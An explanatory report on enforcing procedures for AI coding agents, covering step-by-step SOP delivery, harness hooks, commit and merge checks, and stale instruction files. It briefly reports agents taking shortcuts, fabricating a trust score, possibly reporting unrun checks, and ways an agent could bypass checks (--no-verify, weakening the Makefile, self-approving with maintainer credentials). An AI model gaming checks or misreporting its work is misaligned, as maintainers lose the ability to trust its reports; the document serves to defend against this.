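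## Enforcing the procedure from outside the model

Even if Tally has `make finish-fix` and a line in `AGENTS.md` about it, an agent can still skip the command. The line is advice, which makes a step more likely but leaves the choice to the model. With enforcement, ordinary software either runs the step itself or blocks further work until there is evidence that the step was done.

Anthropic makes a similar distinction in its advice on Claude Code. If something must never happen, "an instruction is the wrong tool", because the model may break the rule in a long session, in an ambiguous situation, or after reading a file with planted instructions. Anthropic recommends a hook for things that should happen every time, such as running a formatter after each edit.

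### Releasing one step at a time

Schabert and Peters (2026), in *One Step at a Time*, tested a form of enforcement on business procedures. They gave agents the same text in two ways. In one condition, the whole procedure was in the system prompt. In the other, a server released it in pieces:

1. The system prompt names the procedure, forbids improvisation, and tells the model to start by calling a tool named `run_sop`.
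2. The server returns the first step.
3. The model carries out the step and reports what it did and found.
4. The server stores the report and returns the next step, until there are none left.

The server uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside tools. The model can't plan its own route through the later steps because it can't see them.

The tasks come from *SOP-Bench* (Nandi, Datta and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of standard operating procedures. Industry experts drafted procedures for work such as classifying dangerous goods and registering patients. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then refined the drafts and generated test data and mock tools, which the experts checked. The tools return stored results, so an agent's calls don't affect any real system. The benchmark's own success rate depends only on the final answer.

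Schabert and Peters ran 15,475 trials in 13 of the benchmark's domains with four open-weight models: Kimi K2.5, GLM 5, DeepSeek V3.2 and the much smaller Ministral 3 8B. None of them is among the strongest current models. Each model attempted each task once per condition. The main results cover 12 domains and exclude video annotation, whose many branches make adherence hard to measure.

The study relies on three measures:

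- **Coverage** = expected tools that the agent called ÷ all expected tools for the task. A trial counts as adherent if coverage is at least one half.
- **Grounded success** = adherent trials with a correct answer ÷ all trials.
- **Path consistency** = the share of adherent trials in a domain that follow the most common sequence of tool calls.

Tally's discount fix has a coverage of 1/4, so it would count as a success but not a grounded one. Suppose eight of ten Tally runs are adherent, and six of those eight follow the order A, B, C, D. Path consistency is then 6/8, or 75%. It measures only how alike the runs are, so it would be 100% if every run did A, B and C in that order and left out the changelog.

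### Fewer answers without the procedure

The first number in each pair below is for putting the whole procedure in the prompt, and the second is for giving the model one step at a time.

| Model | Adherent trials | Path consistency | Grounded success | Change in all correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 76% → 95% | 53% → 58% | 61.0% → 67.5% | +2.3 points |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 86% → 97% | 65% → 78% | 78.6% → 79.0% | −2.5 points |
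| GLM 5 | 92% → 99% | 70% → 77% | 84.8% → 82.0% | −4.7 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 95% → 99% | 74% → 79% | 85.5% → 83.8% | −3.8 points |

When the prompt contained the whole procedure, models reached a correct answer without following it in 2.1–4.5% of trials, depending on the model. The rate was 0.2–0.3% when they were given one step at a time.

The problem is much larger than these averages suggest in one domain, "know your business", where the agent has to verify a company. With the whole procedure in the prompt, 31–49% of each model's correct answers in this domain came from non-adherent trials. Kimi K2.5 got 71 of the 90 tasks right, but 34 of those answers were ungrounded. When it was given one step at a time, it got only 54 right, all of them grounded. Scoring only the answers would make the agent look worse, even though the number of correct answers backed by the prescribed checks rose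 from 37 to 54.

An agent can reach the right answer without following the procedure, as happened in a warehouse domain that Schabert and Peters excluded. The agent had to call a tool that compared barcodes, but the tool was faulty and contradicted the answer key in 62 of 150 cases. When DeepSeek V3.2 had the whole procedure in its prompt, it read the barcode result directly from the task's data and scored 57%. When it received one step at a time, it used the tool as instructed and scored 45%.

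Path consistency improved less clearly than adherence. The gains for Kimi K2.5 and Ministral were small enough to be due to chance. In the dangerous goods domain, GLM 5 went from six different sequences of calls to one, but Kimi K2.5 went from one to four. Ministral's average number of sequences per domain rose by about half. Some of that rise may come from having more adherent trials to count, but Schabert and Peters also found real variation in the order of Ministral's calls, mostly in procedures with branches.

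### How much of the gain is built in

The drop in ungrounded answers follows partly from the design. A model that has seen only the first step has less to base an early answer on, because it can get the decision rules in the later steps only by continuing through the procedure.

However, the server doesn't guarantee that the model did the work. As Schabert and Peters describe it, the server moves on when the model reports a step as complete, so a model could report a check it never ran. Even when Ministral received one step at a time, 3 of its 39 correct answers on "know your business" were ungrounded. In tests on the benchmark's first version, Nandi, Datta and colleagues (2025) also saw an agent make up a user's trust score when the tool for calculating it failed.

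The adherence measure is lenient, too. It doesn't account for the order of the calls, their inputs, or whether the agent used the results. An agent that called half of the expected tools would pass. Setting the threshold anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7 doesn't change the direction of the adherence results, but requiring every expected tool reverses them for two models, with adherence falling from 87% to 84% for GLM 5 and from 89% to 83% for Kimi K2.5.

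This reversal doesn't prove that the two models skipped more steps, because the benchmark doesn't list which tools each task needs. Some procedures let the agent stop early, and for two branching domains the researchers inferred the expected tools from correct runs that had the whole procedure in the prompt. Using correct step-by-step runs instead would favour step-by-step delivery by a similar margin. The evidence for better adherence is therefore strong for Ministral and uncertain for the more capable models.

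It's also unclear which part of the method helped. The server hid the later steps, but it also gave the model shorter instructions when it needed them and added advice, such as treating an empty tool result as success. Schabert and Peters suggest a test in which the agent sees one step at a time but can ask for any step. If that agent did equally well, the enforcement would be unnecessary.

The step-by-step condition had one more advantage. Before the main trials, the researchers corrected mistakes in the procedures using only the records of step-by-step pilot runs. Both conditions then used the corrected text, but the corrections may have suited the step-by-step condition better. The pilot tasks were also included in the final evaluation.

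### What capable models lose

All three larger models gave fewer correct answers when given one step at a time. Schabert and Peters attribute this mainly to the removal of shortcuts. Accuracy among adherent trials also fell by 6–10 points for every model. They explain that the adherent group now included hard cases that the models would previously have abandoned or solved by a shortcut.

That can't fully explain the result for GLM 5. Adding hard cases to the adherent group lowers the group's accuracy, but it can't reduce the number of grounded successes, which also fell. Some tasks that GLM 5 had solved by following the procedure must have gone wrong when it saw one step at a time. The size of this loss is uncertain, because GLM 5 comes out 0.8 points ahead on grounded success if every domain counts equally.

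Step-by-step delivery reduced grounded success most on procedures with many branches. Averaged over the four models, the drop was 21.6 points in video classification. The benchmark also has two versions of a procedure for detecting abuse of referral rewards. According to Nandi and colleagues, the easy version has three tools and three possible outcomes, and the hard version has six tools and seven outcomes. Grounded success fell by 6.4 points on the easy version and 14.0 points on the hard one.

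An agent that sees only the current step can't tell that a later step will need a detail it could record now, or that a rule further down fits the case better. In the pilot runs for customer service, the procedure had the model consider escalating a case before checking whether it was already resolved. Agents that took one step at a time, whether grounded or not, did 14 points worse there than agents with the full text. The step records showed where the runs went wrong, and another agent reordered the rules in under a minute, which cut the gap to 4 points.

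The largest gains were in domains where agents had been ignoring the procedure. On a task to detect faked web traffic, Ministral's grounded success rose from 6% to 64% and DeepSeek V3.2's from 9% to 68%.

Step-by-step delivery also cost 2.1–2.9 times as much per trial and took 2.2–2.8 times as long, because the harness sent the growing conversation again at every step. Prompt caching, which makes repeated text cheaper to process, would reduce the difference, but the researchers didn't use it.

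They present Ministral, the small model, as a cheap alternative that costs about 3.5 times less per grounded answer than Kimi K2.5. But that figure is for both models taking one step at a time, which Kimi K2.5 doesn't need to do for accuracy. With the whole procedure in its prompt, Kimi K2.5 costs about 2.5 cents per grounded answer, compared with 1.5 cents for Ministral taking one step at a time. It also gives grounded answers to 85.5% of the tasks, compared with Ministral's 67.5%.

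Tally's four steps would suit this method because they hardly branch. A server could release step A, run the new test itself to confirm that it fails, and only then release step B, whereas the server in the experiment had to rely on the model's report. But hiding a step enforces the order only if the agent needs the hidden text to do the work. Here the agent already knows from the user's request what to fix, so it could still fix the bug before asking for step B.

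### Exact wording, and the shortcuts it allows

Both conditions used procedures that Schabert and Peters had rewritten in more exact language, using the keywords MUST, SHOULD and MAY from RFC 2119, a 1997 document that defines how internet standards express requirements and recommendations. In one procedure, "calculate the safety data sheet score" became an instruction that the model MUST call a particular tool.

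Keywords alone made almost no difference in early tests. The version that worked also named the tool and its inputs for each step, gave numerical thresholds for decisions, and said what to do in unusual cases. The comparison used DeepSeek V3.2 in 12 domains.

| Version of the procedure | Correct | Grounded success | Share of correct answers that were ungrounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 60.8% | 60.6% | 0.3% |
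| Original text with a list of tools | 61.5% | 61.2% | 0.4% |
| Exact wording | 82.6% | 78.4% | 5.1% |
| Exact wording, one step at a time | 78.0% | 77.8% | 0.2% |

For this model, better writing raised grounded success by almost 18 points, far more than enforcement did. Some of that gain may come from the corrections made during the pilot runs, and the result might differ for other models.

Exact wording also made shortcuts more common. Schabert and Peters attribute this to the model being able to infer the answer from a more explicit procedure without calling the tools. For example, if the procedure gives the exact score at which a shipment becomes dangerous, the model can estimate the score from the task's data and apply the rule. With vaguer wording, it has to call the tools to find out what the rule means in practice.

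Strands Agents' *Introducing Strands Agent SOPs* promotes the same keywords as a compromise between letting the model plan and coding every step. Strands is a project of Amazon Web Services, where Schabert also works. The post reports that Amazon's teams use thousands of such procedures, but it doesn't include data on how well agents follow them.

Tally's maintainers could rewrite step C as: "After your last edit in `src/`, you MUST run `make check`. If it fails, you MUST fix the cause and run it again." They should be careful about asking for written proof, though. If the guide also requires every pull request to contain the line "make check: passed", an agent can write that line without running anything.

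### Commands that the harness runs

Hooks, the commands that a harness runs at fixed moments, bring enforcement into a coding session. Anthropic lists many such moments for Claude Code, and three of them matter most for Tally:

- **Before a tool call**, a hook can block the call and tell the model why.
- **After a tool call**, a hook can run a formatter or give feedback, but it can't undo what the tool did.
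- **When the agent finishes its response**, a "Stop" hook can send it back to work.

A Stop hook would have caught most of what went wrong in the discount fix. Tally's could work like this:

1. If nothing in `src/` has changed, let the agent finish.
2. If `changes/` has no new file, send the agent back with the message "Add a changelog file for this fix."
3. Run `make check`. If it fails, send the agent back with the errors.

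Some evidence suggests that agents respond well to such messages. When Yang and colleagues replied to GPT-5.3-Codex's submission and named the rule it had broken, it ran the required checks every time. A Stop hook sends that reply automatically.

A hook can fail in ways that are easy to miss. A hook script can block an action by returning an exit code of 2, the number a program gives when it ends to report how it went, or by returning 0 and printing a decision to block in a set format. Many test programs return 1 when a test fails, but according to Anthropic's hooks reference, Claude Code normally treats 1 as a fault in the hook and lets the action go ahead. It does the same if the script is missing or takes too long. For hooks that run before a tool call, maintainers can turn on a setting that blocks the action whenever the hook fails. The setting doesn't affect Stop hooks, so a broken Stop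 hook still lets the agent finish.

Even when a Stop hook works, Claude Code ends the turn after the hook has sent the agent back eight times in a row without a tool call in between, unless someone has raised the limit. The hook also runs when the agent stops only to ask a question, which is another reason for Tally's hook to check first whether anything in `src/` has changed.

Enforcing the order of steps A and B is harder. A hook could block edits to `src/` until `tests/` contains a new failing test. But a hook that monitors only the editing tools will miss changes the agent makes with shell commands. Anthropic suggests monitoring shell commands too and listing the changed files afterwards, which would reveal the early edit but not prevent it. The rule would also block legitimate edits, such as adding a temporary line to `src/` to find where the crash happens.

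Claude Code can also use a second model to make the decision, for instance by judging whether the changelog entry describes the fix. This covers things that a script can't check, but the second model can misjudge them, so it doesn't provide the guarantee that a script does.

Where the hook is stored affects how much the maintainers can rely on it. If they put it inside the bugfix skill, Claude Code activates it only when the skill is invoked, so it does nothing if the agent never opens the skill. A hook in the project's settings file applies from the start of the session, but a user can switch it off, and an agent with permission to edit the file could change it. An organisation's administrators can install hooks that users can't disable, but an open-source project like Tally doesn't control its contributors' machines, and some contributors will use a different harness.

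### Checks before a commit

Git, the program that records changes in most repositories, can run a script before each commit and refuse the commit if the script fails. Tally could use this to run `make check` and look for the changelog file. The script works the same way for people and for every harness, unlike a Claude Code hook.

The check doesn't always run. Git doesn't activate a project's scripts when someone copies the repository, so each contributor has to install them. Anyone, including an agent, can also skip the check by adding `--no-verify` to the commit command, for example to get past a failing test. And the check runs only when someone commits. In the discount fix, the agent edited the file, reported success and stopped, so the check would not have run until the user committed the change.

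A hook in the harness can close one of these gaps. In Anthropic's example, a policy script runs before any shell command that uses Git. Tally's version could block commands that include `--no-verify`. But Anthropic describes the filter that selects Git commands as best-effort, and recommends Claude Code's permission settings for strict limits.

### Required checks before a merge

Maintainers have the most control when a change enters the main version of the project. GitHub's *About protected branches* explains that a project can set requirements a change must meet before anyone can merge it. One of these is a required status check, in which a separate program tests the proposed change and reports the result to GitHub. According to a reply in *Pushing to a protected branch with required status checks*, an old thread on GitHub's community forum, GitHub doesn't start the checks itself but blocks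 the merge until all of them have reported success.

For Tally, a required check could do the following:

| Step | What the check can guarantee | What it can't |
|---|---|---|
| A. Failing test | The new test fails on the old code and passes on the new code | That the agent wrote the test first, or that it tests the reported bug |
| B. Fix | The change passes all the tests | That the fix is right in cases without a test |
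| C. `make check` | The command succeeds on the submitted code | That the agent ran it |
| D. Changelog | `changes/` contains a new file with some text | That the text is accurate |

For steps A and C, the check gives the maintainers what they want from the step without requiring the agent to perform it. For example, running the new test on the old code shows whether the test detects some difference between the old and new code, regardless of when the agent wrote the test.

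The guarantee depends on the settings. According to an older edition of GitHub's page, anyone with write access can mark a check as successful unless the project accepts results from only one named app. An agent working with a maintainer's credentials could therefore approve its own work. The same edition describes a "strict" option, which requires a change to be up to date with the main version before it is merged. Without it, `make check` might pass on an older version of Tally and fail after the merge. Projects can also exempt people from the rules, and a reply in the forum thread says administrators could bypass required checks unless the project explicitly applied the rules to them.

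An agent could also get past the check by editing the `Makefile` so that `make check` tests less. Tally can guard against this by requiring a maintainer's approval for changes to the `Makefile` and to the check's files. Microsoft's *Branch protections rules and review requirements* describes such reviews for specific paths, as well as rulesets that apply the same requirements to many repositories.

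The check also needs to recognise bug fixes. If it requires a changelog entry for every change in `src/`, an agent that only renames a variable will have to write a pointless entry to get its work merged. If it applies only to pull requests labelled "bug", an agent can avoid it by leaving off the label, perhaps without knowing the label matters. Tally could have a maintainer add the label during review, but then the procedure again depends on someone remembering a step.

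## When departing from the documented procedure is right

Enforcing a procedure only helps if the procedure is right. Suppose Tally's maintainers start generating their release notes automatically and stop using the `changes/` folder, but leave step D in the contributor guide. An agent that follows the guide will write files that nobody reads, and a hook that requires those files will make every agent write them.

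The argument for letting agents depart from documented procedures is that the documents go out of date, leave out what experienced staff know, and prescribe steps that a particular task doesn't need.

### How often the files are wrong

Teams often write instructions for agents once and never update them. In *A Few Pages of Markdown*, Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied private repositories from 27 companies and found that 73.8% of the files that configure AI tools never changed after the first commit. Popular public projects seem to update theirs more often. Ghimire and Damian note that in Zarzycki's census, four in five sets of agent instructions had later edits, although an edit to any one file presumably counted as an edit to the whole set.

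An old file can still be correct, so Ghimire and Damian compared 3,602 context files with the code they describe. Their program could not find 5.3% of the 41,090 files and folders that these context files mention. After reviewing a sample by hand, the researchers estimate that only 2.2% of the mentions are real errors, compared with 3.5% in the same projects' READMEs. When a code change made a mention wrong, developers corrected or removed it in 61% of cases, usually in the same commit. The rest had been wrong for a median of 59 days. The study followed each file for only about two months, so more errors may build up over longer periods.

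Rules about the code's structure did worse. Ghimire and Damian checked 184 rules about which parts of a project may import other parts or use a given library. The code already broke 33 of them (18%) when they were written down, and nearly all 33 stayed broken. In 26 of the 33 cases, all the offending code was older than the project's first context file. These rules hadn't gone out of date, and some described a design the team was still working towards.

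Neither figure measures how often a sequence of steps goes out of date, but it does happen. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) reports that for 24 days, `AGENTS.md` in Codex's own repository included an instruction to update a document that no longer existed.

### What agents do with a stale file

Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file prescribes one convention and the existing code uses another. In one project, the file prescribes `print` for status messages, while every module uses Python's `logging` library. Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6 Sol each added a feature to every project, and each feature required four or five choices between the two conventions. Across the projects, each convention appeared in the instruction files about as often as in the code, so a model's preferences couldn't decide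 the result.

Each agent worked on every project four times, twice without changes and twice with a sentence added to the user's personal instruction file. The sentence was an instruction to follow the existing code wherever the documentation conflicted with it, and to list each inconsistency in the final reply.

| | Claude Code, without → with the sentence | Codex, without → with the sentence |
|---|---|---|
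| Choices that match the existing code | 7.5% → 94.4% | 0.8% → 88.3% |
| Runs that report the conflict | 79 → 80 of 80 | 2 → 80 of 80 |
| Runs that rewrite existing code to match the file | 0 → 0 | 20 → 0 |
| Runs that pass all tests | 100% → 100% | 78.8% → 100% |

Without the sentence, 90.1% of all choices matched the stale file. Claude Code nearly always noticed and reported the conflict but mostly followed the file. Codex rewrote working code in 20 runs, a quarter of its total, removing a median of 198 lines. The project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20 runs.

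Xu and Wu give three causes:

1. **Wording.** "Use print() for progress messages" is phrased as a command, but it records how the code looked when someone wrote the line.
2. **Delivery.** The harness gives the model the file as an instruction, while the code arrives as the output of a file-reading tool.
3. **Training.** Developers train models to rank instructions above tool output, so that text planted in a web page or file can't take control of the agent.

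On this account, the sentence works because it is also an instruction and it covers this conflict. The results fit that account, but they also fit a simpler one. An agent that reads "Use print()" in a project full of `logging` calls could reasonably conclude that the team wants new code to use `print`. The sentence would correct that misunderstanding however the model ranks its inputs. To separate the two explanations, the researchers could put the stale line in a file that the agent has to open, so that it also arrives as tool output.

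Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026) found in *The Working Set of a Coding Agent* that agents followed a written standard over contradicting code in all 39 of their trials. They then compared three conditions. Agents wrote the better form of code in 100% of decisions when they had a correct standard, 33% when they had only good existing code as an example, and 0% when the standard demanded the worse form. Deleting a stale standard therefore helps, but Xu and Wu's sentence telling agents to follow the code did much better, even with the stale file still in place. The tasks differed, but adding an explicit instruction like theirs may matter more than removing the stale standard.

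"Follow the code" was always the right instruction in Xu and Wu's experiment because the file was always the outdated source, but it would be wrong for many of the violated rules that Ghimire and Damian found. One project's file prohibits imports of MUI, a library of interface components, because the team is removing it. The code had 132 such imports when someone wrote the rule and 74 at the time of the study. An agent given Xu and Wu's instruction might add another. Ghimire and Damian suggest that maintainers mark such rules as goals and list the current exceptions.

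The sentence also barely applies to procedures, because the code in `src/` can't contradict an instruction to run `make check`. Xu and Wu themselves say that an agent should obey a rule such as "run the tests before you commit", but can check a description of the code against the code. In practice, rules and descriptions are sometimes hard to tell apart. When Zarzycki used language models to sort statements into the two groups, a human reviewer agreed with their labels 82–83% of the time.

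### What experienced staff know

*Separation of Skilling Context for Standard Operating Procedure-based Agents* (Nakayama, Sota and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an expense approval procedure that covers expenses under $250 and excludes those over $250, but doesn't address an expense of exactly $250. The procedure also requires a manager's approval without explaining how to identify the manager. An experienced employee knows these things, but an agent has to guess, look them up or ask.

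To recover this knowledge, the researchers had a language model turn each procedure into a skill, and a developer corrected the result. Their system then extracted the corrections, added business rules to the procedure, kept technical details in a separate file, and generated the skill again from both. Three procedures grew from 21, 32 and 44 lines to 72, 110 and about 95, with several hundred more lines of technical detail. The regenerated skill was equivalent to the developer's version in eight of nine attempts.

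A larger test with eight procedures was less encouraging. A language model judged 58% of the new skills equivalent when it had the extracted knowledge and some extra labels, 29% when it had only the knowledge, and 12% when it had neither. The missing details also came from a developer who worked from an automatically generated list of gaps, and a model had written one of the three original procedures. The study shows that short procedures leave a lot unspecified, but it doesn't show how much experienced staff would have added.

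The gains that Schabert and Peters got from more exact wording, like the previous result, are a better argument for asking than for departing from the procedure. Deciding what happens at exactly $250 fills a gap in the procedure, which still applies. Departing makes sense when the written step can't work, for example when the only person who can approve an expense has left the company.

### Steps that a task doesn't need

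Skipping a documented step is sometimes sensible. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-5 mini often skipped the reproduction test on easier bugs, where the bug report probably already contained enough to locate the fault, and followed the plan more closely on harder ones.

Liu and colleagues also found that models generally fixed fewer bugs with a plan that left out a phase than with no plan at all. GPT-5 mini did much worse when the plan omitted validation, which the researchers attribute to its reliance on tests to catch and correct wrong patches. But DeepSeek-V3 did only slightly worse without validation, and DeepSeek-R1's decline was partly due to its formatting errors.

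*Evaluating AGENTS.md* tested whether real context files help agents complete tasks. The researchers first published it in February 2026 and have since revised some of the figures. They ran four agents on 300 tasks from SWE-bench, with and without a context file generated by the agent's own model. They also built a set of 138 tasks from 12 less popular Python projects whose developers had written context files. The table gives results for the second set.

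| Agent | Success: no file | Success: generated file | Success: developers' file | Cost per task: no file → developers' file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2% | 65.2% | 70.3% | $1.15 → $1.30 |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | 65.2% | 68.1% | 68.1% | $0.38 → $0.54 |
| Codex, GPT-5.1 mini | 54.3% | 50.7% | 55.8% | $0.18 → $0.19 |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3-30B | 45.7% | 47.1% | 53.6% | $0.13 → $0.15 |

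On average, the developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4 percentage points and the generated files lowered it by about 2. Either change could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of file was statistically significant. Generated files raised costs by 20% on SWE-bench and 23% on the new tasks. Developers' files raised them by about 19%, averaged over the four agents.

The extra cost came from agents following the instructions in the files. They ran more tests, searched and read more files, and used more of the project's own tools. The repository overviews in many of the files didn't help agents reach the relevant code sooner. Removing the testing section from generated files reduced GPT-5.2's costs by 21% on the new tasks and 16% on SWE-bench, with no detectable change in success.

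Much of the text also repeated what agents could find elsewhere. When the researchers deleted all the projects' other documentation, generated files raised success by 2.7 points on average. *Compact Documentation for Coding Agents* (2026) reports a similar pattern in small experiments, where a description helped only if it stated an intention or requirement that the code didn't show. Tally's changelog rule is such a requirement.

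### Why other studies found shorter runs

In January 2026, Lulla, Zhang and colleagues published an apparently opposite result in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files on the Efficiency of AI*. They had Codex recreate 124 small pull requests from ten repositories, with and without `AGENTS.md`. With the file, the median run took 70 seconds instead of 99 (28.6% less) and produced 16.6% less output. They confirmed that 50 of the results were genuine attempts but didn't otherwise evaluate correctness, so some of the reduction could come from less thorough work.

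The two results conflict less than they seem. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* measured steps and monetary cost, while Lulla and colleagues measured time and tokens. Median total tokens in their study actually rose by 1.3% with the file, because input makes up most of the total. Their tasks were also limited to changes of at most 100 lines in five files.

In July, Khatri's *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) compared 288 runs on 17 tasks from three projects. Agents worked without a context file, with the file in every prompt, or with a folder of notes to consult when needed.

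| | No context file | File always in the prompt | Notes to consult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 53.3% | 55.6% | 55.6% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 58.8% | 56.9% | 52.9% |

These success rates show no measurable effect, but the experiment would often have missed even a 30-point difference. Khatri estimates that reliably detecting a 10-point difference would take 120 to 200 tasks. In the near-misses Khatri inspected, the agents failed on the design or details of the code, which no general guide would have supplied.

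Khatri suggests that the earlier studies disagreed because they tested different agents. This explanation is doubtful. Khatri describes *Evaluating AGENTS.md* as a study of Claude agents, but two of its four agents ran in Codex, the harness that Lulla and colleagues used.

Khatri's data includes opshin, a compiler project whose context file includes a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. With the file in the prompt, Claude Code ran the full suite 2.4 times per run instead of 3.7, and the average run was 23% shorter. With only five tasks, this could be chance, but it suggests that a context file can shorten runs by steering agents away from wasteful steps and lengthen them by adding steps. Its overall effect would then depend on what it contains.

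All three studies would count Tally's changelog entry only as a cost, so their results can't show that such steps are unnecessary.

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues measured code complexity in repositories whose first AI tool was an agent. After adoption, complexity rose by 53% in projects with no AI configuration files and by 27% in projects with some. The comparison was observational, and teams that write such files may simply be more careful.

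### How agents can follow instructions and still break a third of the rules

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* concludes that agents follow context files well. Other studies, which counted different things, found that agents break many of the rules they receive.

| Study | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Evaluating AGENTS.md* | How often agents use a tool, depending on whether the context file names it | `uv`, a Python package manager: 1.6 uses per task if named, under 0.01 if not |
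| *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* | Whether each applicable rule was satisfied, in the result and in the agent's conduct | About a third of the rules broken, even with a local rules file |
| Voria and colleagues | Whether commits satisfied each instruction that a program could test | 59.8% average compliance |

The first measure shows whether an instruction changes behaviour, and the other two show whether the agent complies each time. In McMillan's experiment, roughly two-thirds of functions had the marker comment with the instruction, and none did without it. The agent followed the instruction by the first measure but broke it about a third of the time by the second.

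The figure for `uv` probably also exaggerates the effect of naming a tool, since most projects that name it also use it. On the same tasks, agents did use such tools more with the context file than without it, so the effect is real, but its size is uncertain.

The instructions also differ in whether they help the agent with its task. When an agent has to run a project's code, a line about `uv` gives it a way to do so. Many rules in SWE-CC instead require work that the fix doesn't need, such as release notes or a disclosure of AI use. Agents may well be better at using helpful information than at doing extra work for someone else.

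### When to follow, ask or depart

The developers' guidance covers only part of this question. According to Xu and Wu, OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave, gives tool output no authority of its own. They also report that Claude Code introduces `CLAUDE.md` with an order to follow the instructions exactly as written. Anthropic asks users in its documentation to remove outdated lines and explains what happens when two instruction files conflict, but Xu and Wu found nothing there about conflicts between a file and the code. *What Should I Do?* (2026) proposes that agents ask before acting on missing context and stop before applying a consequential change.

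The evidence in this section suggests a rule, though nobody has tested it. An agent should follow a documented step if other people or programs rely on it. The step is optional if its only purpose is to help the agent reach a result that the agent can check. An agent often can't see who relies on a step, so it should follow the step when in doubt.

Applied to Tally, with three invented lines added to its four steps, the rule works out as follows.

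| Line in the guide | Who relies on it | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Write a test that fails because of the bug (A) | Reviewers and later contributors | Supply the test; writing it after the fix is acceptable if the agent confirms that it fails on the old code |
| Run `make check` (C) | Maintainers | Run it, and report any failure to run it instead of quietly substituting another test |
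| Add a changelog file (D) | Users and maintainers | Add it, even for a one-line fix |
| "Read the design notes before editing" | Nobody but the agent | Skip it if the bug report already identifies the faulty line |
| "Amounts are stored as floats" | Nobody, if it is false | Check the code, follow the code and report the error |
| "Don't import `old_tax`; we are replacing it" | The people doing the replacement | Obey it in new code and leave the old code alone |

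An agent should ask rather than guess when p × c is greater than a, where p is the probability that it guesses wrong, c is the time needed to fix the mistake, and a is the time lost by interrupting someone. If the guide doesn't specify a name for the changelog file, a bad choice takes a minute to fix, so the agent should pick one and mention it. If a wrongly published release would take two working days to clean up, even a 1% chance of error means an expected loss of almost ten minutes, which justifies a two-minute question.

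Projects can't assume that an agent will ask. When Mohammadi and colleagues withheld every fact a task required, Claude Opus reported being blocked in all eight runs and Sonnet in two of eight. GPT-5 in Codex never did, and produced a confident but wrong result each time. Getting agents to report conflicts is easier, since Xu and Wu's sentence got both agents in every run to list the conflicts they found.

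A good-sounding reason isn't enough to justify departing from a binding step, as the models in the cockpit study showed. An agent that departs from one should have read the procedure, have evidence from the project that the step no longer applies, choose an action that is easy to undo, and state the departure where a reviewer will see it. Tally's original discount fix fails the first condition, because the agent never opened the guide.

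The obsolete changelog rule is a closer case. Suppose the agent sees that the release script no longer reads `changes/` and that nobody has added a file there for six months. This is good evidence that step D is out of date. But an unnecessary file does almost no harm and a missing entry might matter, so the agent should still write the file and tell the maintainers that the step looks obsolete. If following the step would overwrite the new release notes, the agent should skip it and explain why in the pull request.
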